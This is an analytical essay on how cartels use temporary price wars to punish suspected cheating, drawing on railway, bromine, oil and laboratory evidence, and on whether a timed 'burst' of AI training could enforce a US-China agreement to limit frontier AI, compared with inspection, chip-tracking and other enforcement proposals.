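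In a cartel, this means that firms only ever produce one of two quantities. They restrict output as long as the price stays within one range. If it leaves that range, they start a price war by switching to a high output, and they stay there as long as the price remains within a second range. Nobody fixes the length of the war in advance. Firms are supposed to flood the market during the war, so a price that is too high suggests that one of them held back, and the war continues.

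Using the payoffs in the restraint and racing table, Levin analyses a simple rule under which both parties restrain themselves after a good signal and race after a bad one, so a race lasts until the next good signal. Suppose the probability of a good signal is 90% if both restrain themselves, 50% if one races and 20% if both race, and the discount factor is 0.95. The agreement is then worth 14.3 after a good signal and 11.3 after a bad one. A party that cheats gains 1 but raises the chance of a bad signal by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of 1.13. During a race, a party that restrained itself alone would give up 1 for an expected benefit of 0.85 from the higher chance of a good signal. Neither party therefore gains by departing from the rule. A race lasts five periods on average, but one in five ends after a single period and about one in nine lasts more than ten.

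This rule is not the best available. A fixed punishment of four periods would make the agreement worth 14.8, and the highest possible value for parties that always act alike is 15. The parties can reach 15 with a lottery that both can observe. After an alarm, they draw lots and, depending on the result, either race forever, which is the worst continuation in this game, or forgive the alarm completely.

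### A lottery, seven months or one terrible month

In the earlier monthly example, the shortest sufficient punishment was seven months of racing, which made the agreement worth 15.55 to an honest party. The parties could instead draw lots after each alarm, with a 30% chance of racing forever and a 70% chance of no punishment. The agreement would then be worth 15.56, but false alarms would end it permanently after about five and a half years on average. The two values are nearly equal only because a monthly discount factor of 0.95 gives almost no weight to anything that far away. A government that cared more about the long run would have good reason to prefer the seven-month punishment.

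The third way to impose the same loss would be a shorter, harsher punishment, called a stick. If the parties had an action that gave each of them −3.9 for a month, compared with 0 from racing, one month of it would deter cheating as effectively as seven months of racing. Honest parties would then spend 5% of their time in punishment instead of 26%.

They would be no better off, however, since the agreement would again be worth 15.56. To deter cheating for a given gain and a given signal, a punishment must impose a certain total loss, here about 4.7, whether the parties bear it in one month or over seven. Honest parties lose that amount at every false alarm, however harsh the punishment. A harsher punishment does end sooner, and it can sustain an agreement among parties too impatient for any long punishment to deter.

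Each party would also have to go through with the terrible month. If a party could avoid the harm by not taking part, it would get 0 and so gain 3.9. It would lose 4.4 if the punishment were repeated, so it would take part only if the other side noticed shirking at least 88% of the time. In this example, the parties catch a cheater only half the time in normal months, so they would need to monitor each other much more accurately during the punishment.

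### An action worse than competition

All this assumes that the parties have an action that leaves everyone worse off than ordinary competition does. The restraint and racing table has none. A party can always get at least 0 by racing, so permanent racing, which gives it exactly 0, is already the worst possible punishment. Manea notes that in any prisoner's dilemma, ordinary competition holds each player to the lowest payoff that the others can force on it. A cartel is different because a firm can't protect its Cournot profit of 1/9 when its rival floods the market. It can guarantee itself only the 0 it gets by shutting down, and Abreu's punishments make use of the gap between 0 and 1/9.

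If a party can avoid the harsh action on its own and get the ordinary racing payoff of 0, as in the monthly example, the harsh action can only shorten the punishment. The largest gain that any punishment can deter is still 4.38, as with permanent racing. To deter a larger gain, each party must be able to harm the other in a way that the other can't avoid by refusing to take part. In a restraint agreement, that harm would have to be worse for both governments than an all-out race.

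## Have temporary price wars kept real cartels and laboratory subjects honest?

The cartel that economists have studied most closely is the Joint Executive Committee, a group of American railways that fixed the price of carrying grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, which was legal until 1887. Ellison (2022) lists its main members as the New York Central, the Pennsylvania and the Baltimore and Ohio. Their manager, Albert Fink, announced a price every week and had workers count the loaded wagons leaving Chicago. Each railway therefore knew how much the others carried, but not whether they were giving customers secret discounts. The firms in Green and Porter's model instead see the price but not each other's output. In both cases, ordinary swings in demand can hide cheating.

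### Two prices for the same journey

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from January 1880 to April 1886 (328 weeks) to test whether the railways had switched between collusion and price war, or whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain their prices.

Porter estimated two equations together. In the first, the amount of grain sent by rail depends on the price and on whether the Great Lakes were open to ships, which took some of the grain until the route froze. In the second, the price depends on costs, the amount carried and whether the cartel was cooperating that week. The trade press had reported price wars, but Porter did not fully trust its dates, so in his preferred version he used prices and shipments to estimate which weeks were probably weeks of war.

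A model with two pricing rules fitted the data far better than a model with one. The average price was about 28 cents per 100 pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars. After allowing for costs and the amount carried, Porter estimated that the cooperative price was 72% above the war price. At the start of one war, the official price fell from 35 cents to 16 in a single week. It later fell to 12 cents, and Ellison thinks the railways were losing money at that price. If so, part of that war was harsher than ordinary competition, as in Abreu's model.

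Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, repeated Porter's analysis and counted the stable weeks in each year. The rest were weeks of price war.

| Year | Weeks of data | Weeks of price war according to the press | Weeks of price war according to Porter's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 1881 | 52 | 37 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 4 | 11 |
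| 1883 | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| 1884 | 52 | 30 | 19 |
| 1885 | 52 | 40 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 328 | 125 (38%) | 82 (25%) |

Both counts put most of the price wars in 1881, 1884 and 1885. Porter's method chooses the dates that best explain the prices, so it was bound to fit the prices better than the press reports did. But Mariuzzo and Walsh also found a US Senate report from 1893 that separately recorded the weeks when the cartel departed from the recommended rate. It shows that the cartel was unstable in just under a quarter of all weeks, close to Porter's figure.

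How much the railways gained from colluding is less certain. Porter's model uses the standard formula

(price − cost)/price = θ/ε,

where ε is the percentage by which shipments fall when the price rises by 1%. The value of θ is 1 for a monopoly, 1/3 for three equal firms in Cournot competition, and 0 for firms that sell at cost. If the railways sold at cost during price wars, Porter's estimates imply a θ of 0.34 in cooperative weeks, according to lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare. The cartel would then have done no better, even between wars, than three Cournot competitors.

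That figure rests on an ε of about 0.8, which is puzzling because at that value the railways could have raised the price and carried less grain for more money. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, allowed for the fact that demand tends to stay high or low for weeks at a time and estimated ε at 1.8, which raises θ to 0.85. On these figures, the cartel's price between wars was slightly below the monopoly price, as Porter's theory of the best trigger price predicts.

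### What started the wars?

A cartel that kept collapsing and re-forming would also switch between high and low prices. To find out whether the wars were punishments, Ellison tested two further predictions of Green and Porter's model. A war should last for consecutive weeks, and it should follow a signal that looks like cheating.

He compared the model with a rival account by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, in which firms see demand before they set prices. In that account, firms are most tempted to undercut one another in a boom, when there is the most business to steal, so the cartel lowers its price in booms to make cheating less attractive rather than to punish it.

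The first prediction held up well. Ellison estimated that a cooperating cartel had a 97% chance of cooperating the next week, while one in a price war had a 7% chance of returning to cooperation. If those chances stayed constant, cooperation would last about 38 weeks on average and a price war about 14.

The evidence for the second prediction was weaker. Wars were somewhat more likely to start after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after total shipments had been unexpectedly high. Either could be a sign of secret discounts. But the effects were barely significant, and the estimates were based on only 8 to 11 wars.

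They were also too small to deter cheating. Ellison says a railway that cheated might have gained 10% in market share while raising the chance of a war by only a few percentage points. In the terms of the monthly example, β − α was too small for the punishment to work. Fink may have been too slow to start wars, or he may have used a better signal that Ellison's measures missed. Ellison also found periods of suspiciously high demand, which suggest that some railways gave secret discounts, whereas nobody cheats in Green and Porter's model.

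Mariuzzo and Walsh found a clearer trigger in the New York corn market. The cartel was more likely to become unstable when corn prices there exceeded traders' forecasts. A forecast error of one standard deviation raised the chance of instability by about 3 percentage points in the short run and 15 in the long run. They suggest that each railway saw a boom it had not profited from and could not tell whether its rivals had. Predictable changes in demand, such as when the Great Lakes opened and closed to shipping, affected prices but had no detectable effect on when the price wars began. This fits Green and Porter's model better than Rotemberg and Saloner's. Ellison also found some support for Green and Porter.

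*The JEC Revisited* rates the cartel less highly, calling it "at best partially successful" and often in need of new agreements. It compares the railways, which had borrowed heavily, with the express delivery companies of the same period, which were all creditors and whose cartel had no breakdowns. A firm that may go bankrupt cares less about future profits, so the threat of a price war deters it less. On this view, some of the railway wars were real breakdowns rather than temporary punishments, though the price data alone can't show whether this is right.

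### The bromine letters

Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, used a cartel's contracts, letters and internal memoranda as evidence of what its members intended. The cartel, made up of American and German producers and their distributors, sold bromine, a chemical used in sedatives and dyes, between 1885 and 1914. Its members cooperated about 80% of the time but fought six price wars.

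| Price war | Length in weeks | Fall in price | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–1887 | 22 | 6% | Bargaining |
| 1888 | 12 | 4% | Monitoring |
| 1891–1892 | 82 | 39% | Bargaining |
| 1902 | 6 | 43% | Monitoring |
| 1903 | 21 | 0% | Bargaining |
| 1905–1908 | 201 | 57% | Bargaining |

Only the two wars caused by monitoring problems began as they do in Green and Porter's model, because firms could not tell whether a rival had cheated. Those two wars account for 18 of the 344 weeks of fighting, or 5%. In 1888 the Germans believed that American firms were breaking a promise not to sell in Europe. In 1902 two distributors feared that the Dow Chemical Company, which had just signed contracts with their competitors, was about to undercut them. Neither the American firms nor Dow seems to have meant to cheat.

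Both wars ended after the firms exchanged letters and promised again not to compete on price, rather than after a set number of weeks. This is some evidence that a channel for explaining suspicious signals could shorten undeserved punishments under a restraint agreement. Levenstein calls the monitoring wars short and mild. They were short, but the price fell by 43% in 1902, more than in any of the other wars except the long one of 1905.

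In most of the bargaining wars, a firm openly broke or refused an agreement because it wanted better terms. The war of 1891 began when the cartel's contracts ran out and its members could not agree on how to divide the profits. In 1905 the Germans retaliated for Dow's sales in Europe by offering their product in New York at half the market price. That war lasted almost four years and ended with better terms for Dow.

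During the talks Herbert Dow learned of the Germans' unwritten rule that a firm that showed it could win a given market share in a price war was entitled to the same share in the truce that followed. Levenstein is not surprised that prices spiralled down under such rules. A burst of AI training could escalate in the same way if the side that came out ahead could then demand a looser limit for itself.

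The threat of a price war seems to have helped the cartel more than the wars themselves did. In the 1890s Dow's predecessor, the Midland Chemical Company, could produce over 350,000 pounds of bromine a year but agreed to limit itself to 200,000. It believed that the cartel's distributors had stockpiled 800,000 pounds, which they threatened to sell if Midland refused. Its treasurer warned that the company would come out of a fight "with feathers gone, minus a leg, wings broken, and breath spasmodic". Midland asked to see proof of the stockpile before it gave in.

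Dow had kept the agreement, with modifications, since 1908. When the First World War broke out in August 1914, the German producers suddenly lost the power to punish Dow. Within days, Dow was offering its products to British firms and had raised its price without consulting the German producers.

### From price wars to compensation

The 1908 agreement allowed for price wars as a penalty, but the firms never used them. When they suspected cheating, they tried to find out who was responsible, for example by analysing bromine products that had turned up on the wrong continent to see who had made them. The cheater then paid compensation into the other side's bank account. According to Levenstein, the firms changed their approach because there were fewer of them to watch, they had learned from experience, and price wars encouraged speculation and upset long-term contracts.

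Some later cartels used compensation too. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) report in *Collusion under monitoring of sales* that members of the citric acid and sodium gluconate cartels transferred money by buying from one another. The citric acid firms also hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales figures.

Harrington and Skrzypacz show why such cartels may have had to use compensation rather than price wars. Suppose two firms can see each other's sales but not prices, and they start a price war whenever either firm's market share exceeds 70%. A firm that secretly cuts its price becomes more likely to exceed 70%, but its rival becomes less likely to. For a small price cut, these two effects on the chance of a war cancel out exactly, so the threat of a war deters neither firm, however patient they are. Compensation works because it treats the firm that sold too much differently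 from the firm that sold too little.

The result is exact only if customers buy the same total amount at any price. Ellison's estimates suggest that the railways' customers did not, and the railways could also see each other's shipments but not their discounts. The assumption of a fixed total may be closer to the truth for an AI agreement that monitors each side's share of something in fixed supply, such as advanced chips. If one side's suspicious gain always showed up as the other side's loss, a burst of racing triggered by any lopsided division would not deter small violations. This is an inference from the cartel result, and nobody has tested it.

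### Punishment or bargaining in the oil market?

The oil price war of 2020 superficially resembles a temporary punishment. Saudi Arabia and Russia had been limiting production together since 2017. On 6 March 2020, as the pandemic reduced demand for oil, Russia refused to join an additional cut of 1.5 million barrels a day. Saudi Arabia responded within two days by lowering its prices and announced it would raise output to more than 12 million barrels a day. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell by about a quarter on 9 March. On 12 April the two countries and their partners agreed to cut production by 9.7 million barrels a day, starting in May.

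The price war lasted about five weeks and cooperation then resumed, but it was closer to Levenstein's bargaining wars than to Green and Porter's model. Russia had refused openly, so there was no ambiguous signal to interpret. The existing limits were due to expire at the end of March, much as the bromine contracts had expired in 1891. Nobody had fixed the length of the war in advance, and it ended with new terms instead of a return to the old ones.

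Saudi Arabia probably wanted to make refusal expensive, so the price war was also a punishment in that sense. Russia eventually accepted a cut of about 2.5 million barrels a day, more than the whole group had been asked to make in March. But demand for oil had collapsed in the meantime and the United States was pressing both countries for a deal, so there is no way to tell how much the price war contributed.

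### What people do when the signal is noisy

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls the payoffs and the quality of the signal. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players saw the same imperfect signal of what they had done. Payoffs fell as the signal became noisier, as theory predicts. With little noise, subjects earned less than the theoretical maximum, but with a lot of noise they earned more. That maximum is for players who cooperate only when it serves their own interests, so some subjects must have cooperated when they had no selfish reason to.

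The strategy that best described their behaviour was to compare the latest signal with a single threshold. A bad signal started a punishment of no fixed length, which ended with the next good signal. Levin analysed this type of rule.

A later experiment, *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), changed only what players learned about each other's past moves. One group saw the moves exactly, another saw a noisy public signal, and in the third each player got a noisy private signal. Subjects cooperated in all three groups. With noisy signals, their strategies were more complex and more lenient (slower to punish), which offset some of the harm from the noise.

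Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber reported similar behaviour in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). Their 384 subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In the main treatments, the computer had a 1/8 chance of reversing each player's choice. Players saw what their partner had done but not whether the partner had intended it. The researchers also varied the benefit of cooperation from 1.5 to 4 times its cost.

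Subjects cooperated much more when the benefit was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. In those treatments the successful strategies did not retaliate after the first defection. Many also involved trying to return to cooperation after punishing a partner.

Leniency makes a large difference at this error rate. If two players always intend to cooperate, the chance that the computer reverses neither player's choice in eight rounds is only 12%, so under grim trigger most pairs would soon stop cooperating for good. If they punish only after the same player has defected twice in a row, the chance of getting through eight rounds without a punishment is 82%. But this rule lets a player cheat every other round and face punishment only if the computer reverses one of the cooperative moves in between. A government that used it in a restraint agreement would give a real cheater extra time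 to get ahead.

Reacting quickly may not help either. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had subjects play a repeated Cournot game and varied how long they had to wait before changing their output. Responding quickly normally makes collusion easier because a cheater has less time to profit, but this advantage disappeared when subjects saw only a noisy price.

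Christian Rojas tested both Green and Porter's account and Rotemberg and Saloner's in the laboratory in *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring in Tacit Collusion* (2012). His data fitted permanent price wars better than temporary ones. But a permanent price war does less harm in a laboratory than in a real market, because a game usually ends within minutes and a player who has ruined one can start again in the next, which a cartel member or a government may be unable to do.

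### Who decides when a punishment ends?

People often go back to cooperating after a punishment without being told to, but there is little sign that they choose a fixed length for it. In 1988, Steven Berry and Hugh Briggs used the railway data to test whether the chance of cooperating next week depended only on the cartel's present state, as in the model of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, or also on its earlier history, as it would if price wars ran for a set number of weeks. They concluded that it more likely depended only on the present state.

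Levenstein (1997), in *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion*, repeated the test for bromine and could not reject the first possibility either. But the six wars provide only twelve switches between war and cooperation, and she notes that the data also fit much more complicated strategies. Her documents are more informative, and show that the wars ended when the firms cleared up a misunderstanding or agreed on new terms.

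If two governments wanted a burst of AI training to last exactly three months, they would therefore probably have to write both its length and the signal that starts it into the agreement. Without a written rule, they might ignore the first signal, keep racing until the signals improved, or use the race to bargain for better terms. The cartel and laboratory evidence can't show whether they would follow such a rule. The bromine firms, for example, wrote price wars into their 1908 contract but never had to fight one under it.

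## What would a burst of AI training look like, and what do current proposals use instead?

A burst of AI training would need a written clause to define it, and nobody appears to have published one. Cartels don't need to define a price war because their members already know how to compete. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full restraint agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and the illustration below uses its limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expect superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to threaten human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

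The draft measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. It bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover runs of that size.

### A clause for a burst

| Element | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Limit in force | No training run above 10^24 operations |
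| Public signal | A monthly report by joint inspectors on each side's chips and what they were used for |
| Trigger | More unexplained computing power than a set amount |
| Who declares the alarm | Nobody; it follows from the report unless the suspect explains the figures within five days |
| What the burst releases | The limit on training runs, but not the limits on research or on deploying new models |
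| Length | Three months |
| What ends it | The calendar, without a vote |

In Green and Porter's model, no firm has to declare a price war because all of them can see that the price has crossed the trigger. The draft agreement relies much more on explicit decisions. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, requires the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so the accused government could block it. If a burst needed the same consensus, a government that cheated could block that too.

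Letting either government declare an alarm alone would create the opposite problem, because a government that wanted to race could invent a suspicion. Disputes over whether a government acted legitimately can last for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. An automatic alarm avoids both problems, provided that neither side can easily dispute the inspectors' figures.

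The five days come from the draft's dispute procedure, which requires a government that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues halved that because AI advances quickly.

The clause lifts only the limits on computing power, because the parties can switch chips off again but can't forget a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after three months of unrestricted research, a training run at the old limit could achieve what previously took 1.3 times as many operations. The estimate describes past progress, which could speed up if AI systems do the research themselves.

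The length of the burst also affects what the parties can build. According to Finke, the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. A burst shorter than that would run mainly on chips already in place when the alarm came, while a longer one would give both sides a reason to build data centres, which would still be there after the burst ended.

But the amount of training that could take place in three months depends on the computing power used. If 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran throughout, they could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 300 times the limit for a single run. (This and later figures assume that training achieves 40% of a chip's top speed of about 10^15 operations a second.) A clause might therefore need to cap the computing power as well as the time.

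Both sides could also prepare for a burst. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to expire can prepare in advance for faster development. Similarly, a government that expected an alarm sooner or later could keep spare chips and a planned training run ready.

### What could serve as the signal?

Inspections would give the most direct evidence. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them and check the hardware. It compares hiding a forbidden training run from these inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification by oversight, by proof and by infrastructure, and says that some mechanisms are more mature than others. One form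 of proof is a cryptographic record that lets an inspector check what a developer trained without seeing all the developer's secrets.

Inspectors can only watch the chips they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips would be the first task to become unmanageable as dangerous models needed less computing power. Tracking new chips is easier, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need.

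Existing chips are harder to trace. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and located facilities holding 15% of the total. It looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so governments with inspectors and spies could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

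A better tracking system would still leave gaps. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a US-Chinese regime, proposed by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, that would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites. The other 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips. The next table shows how quickly different numbers of chips could reach the draft agreement's limit if each matched an H100 and all worked together.

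| Number of chips | Why the number matters | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Largest group that the draft allows outside monitored sites | 5 years |
| 1,000 | – | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Roughly the smallest site that satellites reliably detect | 3 days |
| 300,000 | 1.5% of the world's frontier chips | 2 hours |

To catch one forbidden run a month, inspectors would have to notice about 1,000 missing chips, or one in 20,000. A trigger that sensitive would go off immediately and stay on because of uncertainty about the existing stock. The parties would have to either start with a much higher threshold and lower it as they accounted for more chips, or set off the trigger only when chips that inspectors had already counted went missing.

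A third possible signal is how well a model predicts text, measured by its perplexity. For a text of N words or word fragments, this is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th fragment before seeing it. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. A better predictor has a lower one. The sum inside the exponential, averaged and with its minus sign, is the model's loss, the quantity that the first stage of training reduces.

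Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, can make it more capable without improving those predictions, so a limit on perplexity might push developers towards that kind of training.

Perplexity would also be easy to game as a trigger for punishment. A cartel member can push the market price down but can't report a false one, whereas a government that had secretly trained a stronger model could test a weaker one instead, or not mention the new model at all. In the monthly example, no punishment was long enough to deter cheating once the chance that cheating set off the alarm fell below about 25%, and a cheater who controls the signal could easily keep the chance below that. Perplexity would be more useful for defining the limit, with inspectors running the test on models they had found by other means.

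### One bad month or a running score?

The parties also have to decide how much evidence should trigger punishment. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), the players keep testing whether everyone has complied and punish only when the evidence is strong enough. One version tests continually, and another collects a batch of observations before testing.

The continual version uses e-processes, which are running scores that start at 1 and, if everybody complies, have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In the monthly example, a suspicious signal appeared in 5% of honest months and 50% of months with cheating, so each month with a signal would multiply the score by 10, and each month without one would multiply it by 0.53 (50% divided by 95%). One suspicious month at the start would raise the score to 10, which is too low to set off a burst, but a second in a row would raise it to 100.

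Honest parties would then face a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the agreement rather than every month. However, good behaviour would build up credit. After 12 normal months the score would be about 0.0005, and it would take five suspicious months in a row to set off a burst. A government could comply for a year and then cheat for months with little risk. Resetting the score every few months would limit this, but each reset would bring a new chance of a false alarm.

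### Does AI meet Green and Porter's conditions?

Green and Porter set four conditions for an industry to fit their model. AI development clearly meets only one of them.

In price-war models, the industry is stable over time, so each return to collusion puts the firms back where they started and the same rule keeps working. AI changes too quickly for that. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^24 operations would in two years allow a model that now takes 9 × 10^24, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-R1 took. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own. They would restrict research partly for this reason.

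*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit, using tests of what new models can do. The parties to a burst clause would also have to revise the trigger and the length, and they could bargain over each revision. Bargaining caused four of the six price wars in the bromine cartel.

In Green and Porter's model, firms also choose only how much to produce and can't divide up the market, so they can't aim a price war at one rival. This condition doesn't hold for AI, because governments have more choices. A government that respected a limit on computing power could still cheat by improving its algorithms, which a report on chips would not reveal. But governments can also penalize one country, by cutting off its supply of chips or imposing sanctions, and spare the honest side, which makes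 a burst of training less necessary.

In the model, information about the industry is public except for each firm's own output, so honest firms can conclude that a low price means weak demand. AI companies keep their algorithms and strongest models secret, and neither government knows how much the other fears a race. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, but outsiders can compare only the models they know about. After a suspicious signal, an honest government would have good reason to believe that its rival had really cheated, which could make it less willing to return to restraint on schedule.

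AI meets one condition of the price-war models, that the signal reveals conduct only imperfectly, because hidden chips would keep the overall signal noisy even if the evidence from monitored data centres might be nearly perfect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use to be enough in those data centres, with a complete shutdown as the last resort.

A burst could deter cheating without meeting all four conditions, as long as the expected punishment outweighed the gain from cheating. But the parties could not calculate the burst's length once from Green and Porter's formulas and leave it unchanged.

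### What happens to violators under existing proposals

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the first step is a request for an explanation. An inspection can follow, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the violator give up AI hardware. As a last resort, any member may take "Protective Actions" against a project that aims at superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes.

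A country that takes such action must publicly state what would make it stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, the violator has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or the acting country decides that the threat has passed. The other members agree not to retaliate, and the Council reviews whether the action was justified. This punishment is temporary, but its length depends on what the violator does, whereas a burst would end on a set date even if the violator were still hiding chips.

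Al Ramiah and colleagues would rely first on hardware that blocks forbidden training. If that failed, authorities would seize illegal chips and fine data centres. Compensation, which the bromine firms used, would be another finite penalty that falls only on the violator.

Finke assumes that neither side can physically stop the other, so countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He proposes that a country give four months' notice before leaving the agreement. He had in mind a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project took about four months, so members would have time to respond before it was ready. The notice period governs open withdrawal and does not punish secret cheating. A withdrawal would still affect everyone if it ended the agreement, and unlike a burst, it would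 have no date for returning to restraint.

Finke also mentions proposals in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. If both sides withheld their keys for three months after an alarm, both would be punished temporarily without any extra AI training. Nobody appears to have proposed this use of the keys, and it would work only if each government valued its permitted AI enough for the temporary loss to matter.

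In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) discuss a threat meant to bring about an agreement rather than enforce one. They argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and offer to give up throttling in exchange for mutual pacing. Washington could also keep the threat in reserve against later cheating. Export controls on chips would be an obvious means, but the American proposal in September for an AI incident alert system left them out (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

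According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the plan addresses the risk of cheating mainly through technology that would let each side check the other without trusting it, and this technology would take one to two years to develop. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call Plan A an ambitious proposal for an international effort and suggest that in practice it may be better to start with American regulation.

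Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A gives itself only a 3–15% chance of happening and, if it does happen, a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, that 48% is about 0.5% a month, which on its own would lower a monthly discount factor only to 0.995. The 0.95 in the monthly example therefore describes governments that trust their agreement far less or are far less patient.

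In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. A state that sees a rival racing for dominance may threaten to sabotage the rival's project, because it has reason to fear both the rival's success and an accident. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. The three compare this standoff to nuclear deterrence.

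| Proposal | Who bears the penalty | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Burst | Everyone | A fixed date |
| Scher and colleagues | The violator | Evidence that the threat has gone |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | The owner of the illegal chips or data centre | Payment or seizure |
| Finke: loss of reputation | The violator | No set end |
| Finke: withdrawal after notice | Everyone, if the agreement ends | No set end |
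| Goldstein and Salib | China | A mutual deal |
| Plan A, if it collapsed | Everyone | No set end |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | The country whose project is sabotaged | The end of the project |

Military strikes and sabotage are meant to take computing power away from the violator, though they could also harm others if the target struck back. A burst would instead let everyone use more computing power, including the violator. It would therefore be useful mainly when the parties could not tell who had cheated, or could not make the violator accept a milder penalty without using force.

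The formal models leave this possibility open. In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the parties permanently stop cooperating after the first alarm, and in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the game ends before anyone can punish a country that breaks out of the agreement.

A burst would also make sense only to governments that regard a few months of racing as damaging but survivable. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and they want training to stop well before anyone knows exactly where the danger begins. A government that agreed with them would think a three-month burst could cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent.

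## Would a burst cost the cheater more than cheating gained?

Other governments may see a race as no loss, and a burst can't deter them. Suppose one side in the restraint and racing table gets 1.5 from a shared race instead of 0, and still gets 1 from shared restraint. It gets 2 in the period when it cheats and 1.5 in every period of the burst, so it does better throughout than if it had complied. It would even have a reason to set off the alarm on purpose. The agreement needs both sides, so one such government is enough to defeat it.

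### Who would lose from a shared race?

AI development is a dilemma only if everyone does better when all show restraint than when all race, one of the conditions set out in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Models of AI competition differ on whether this condition holds.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number for the strength of the rivalry. If both states advance by one unit, each state's security changes by 1 − ψ. By this formula, a burst of racing hurts both states only if ψ is above 1, meaning that each government minds its rival's progress more than it values its own. If ψ is below 1, both gain from the burst unless they also worry about accidents, which the formula leaves out.

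*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the risk of accidents when two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing gives a state an edge over a rival that pauses, but if the racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. If both race, they have the same odds of winning as if both pause, with the added risk of catastrophe. A shared race is therefore always worse for both states than a shared pause in this model. But the model doesn't include any benefit from having powerful AI sooner, which a government that likes racing presumably cares about.

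The same formulas show when a state would want to cheat. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower of the two levels of technical uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues consider, a state races against a pausing rival only if it rates the harm of losing control of AI at less than 1.6 times the benefit of winning safely. Now suppose that one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both pause. The leader then pauses whenever the other does, but the laggard races unless it rates the harm at more than 3.6 times the benefit, so on these numbers the laggard needs more deterring.

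Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers shared restraint to every other outcome, including racing alone, and races only if it fears that the other will. If they are right, cheating would bring no gain for a burst to outweigh, and the two governments would need reassurance more than threats.

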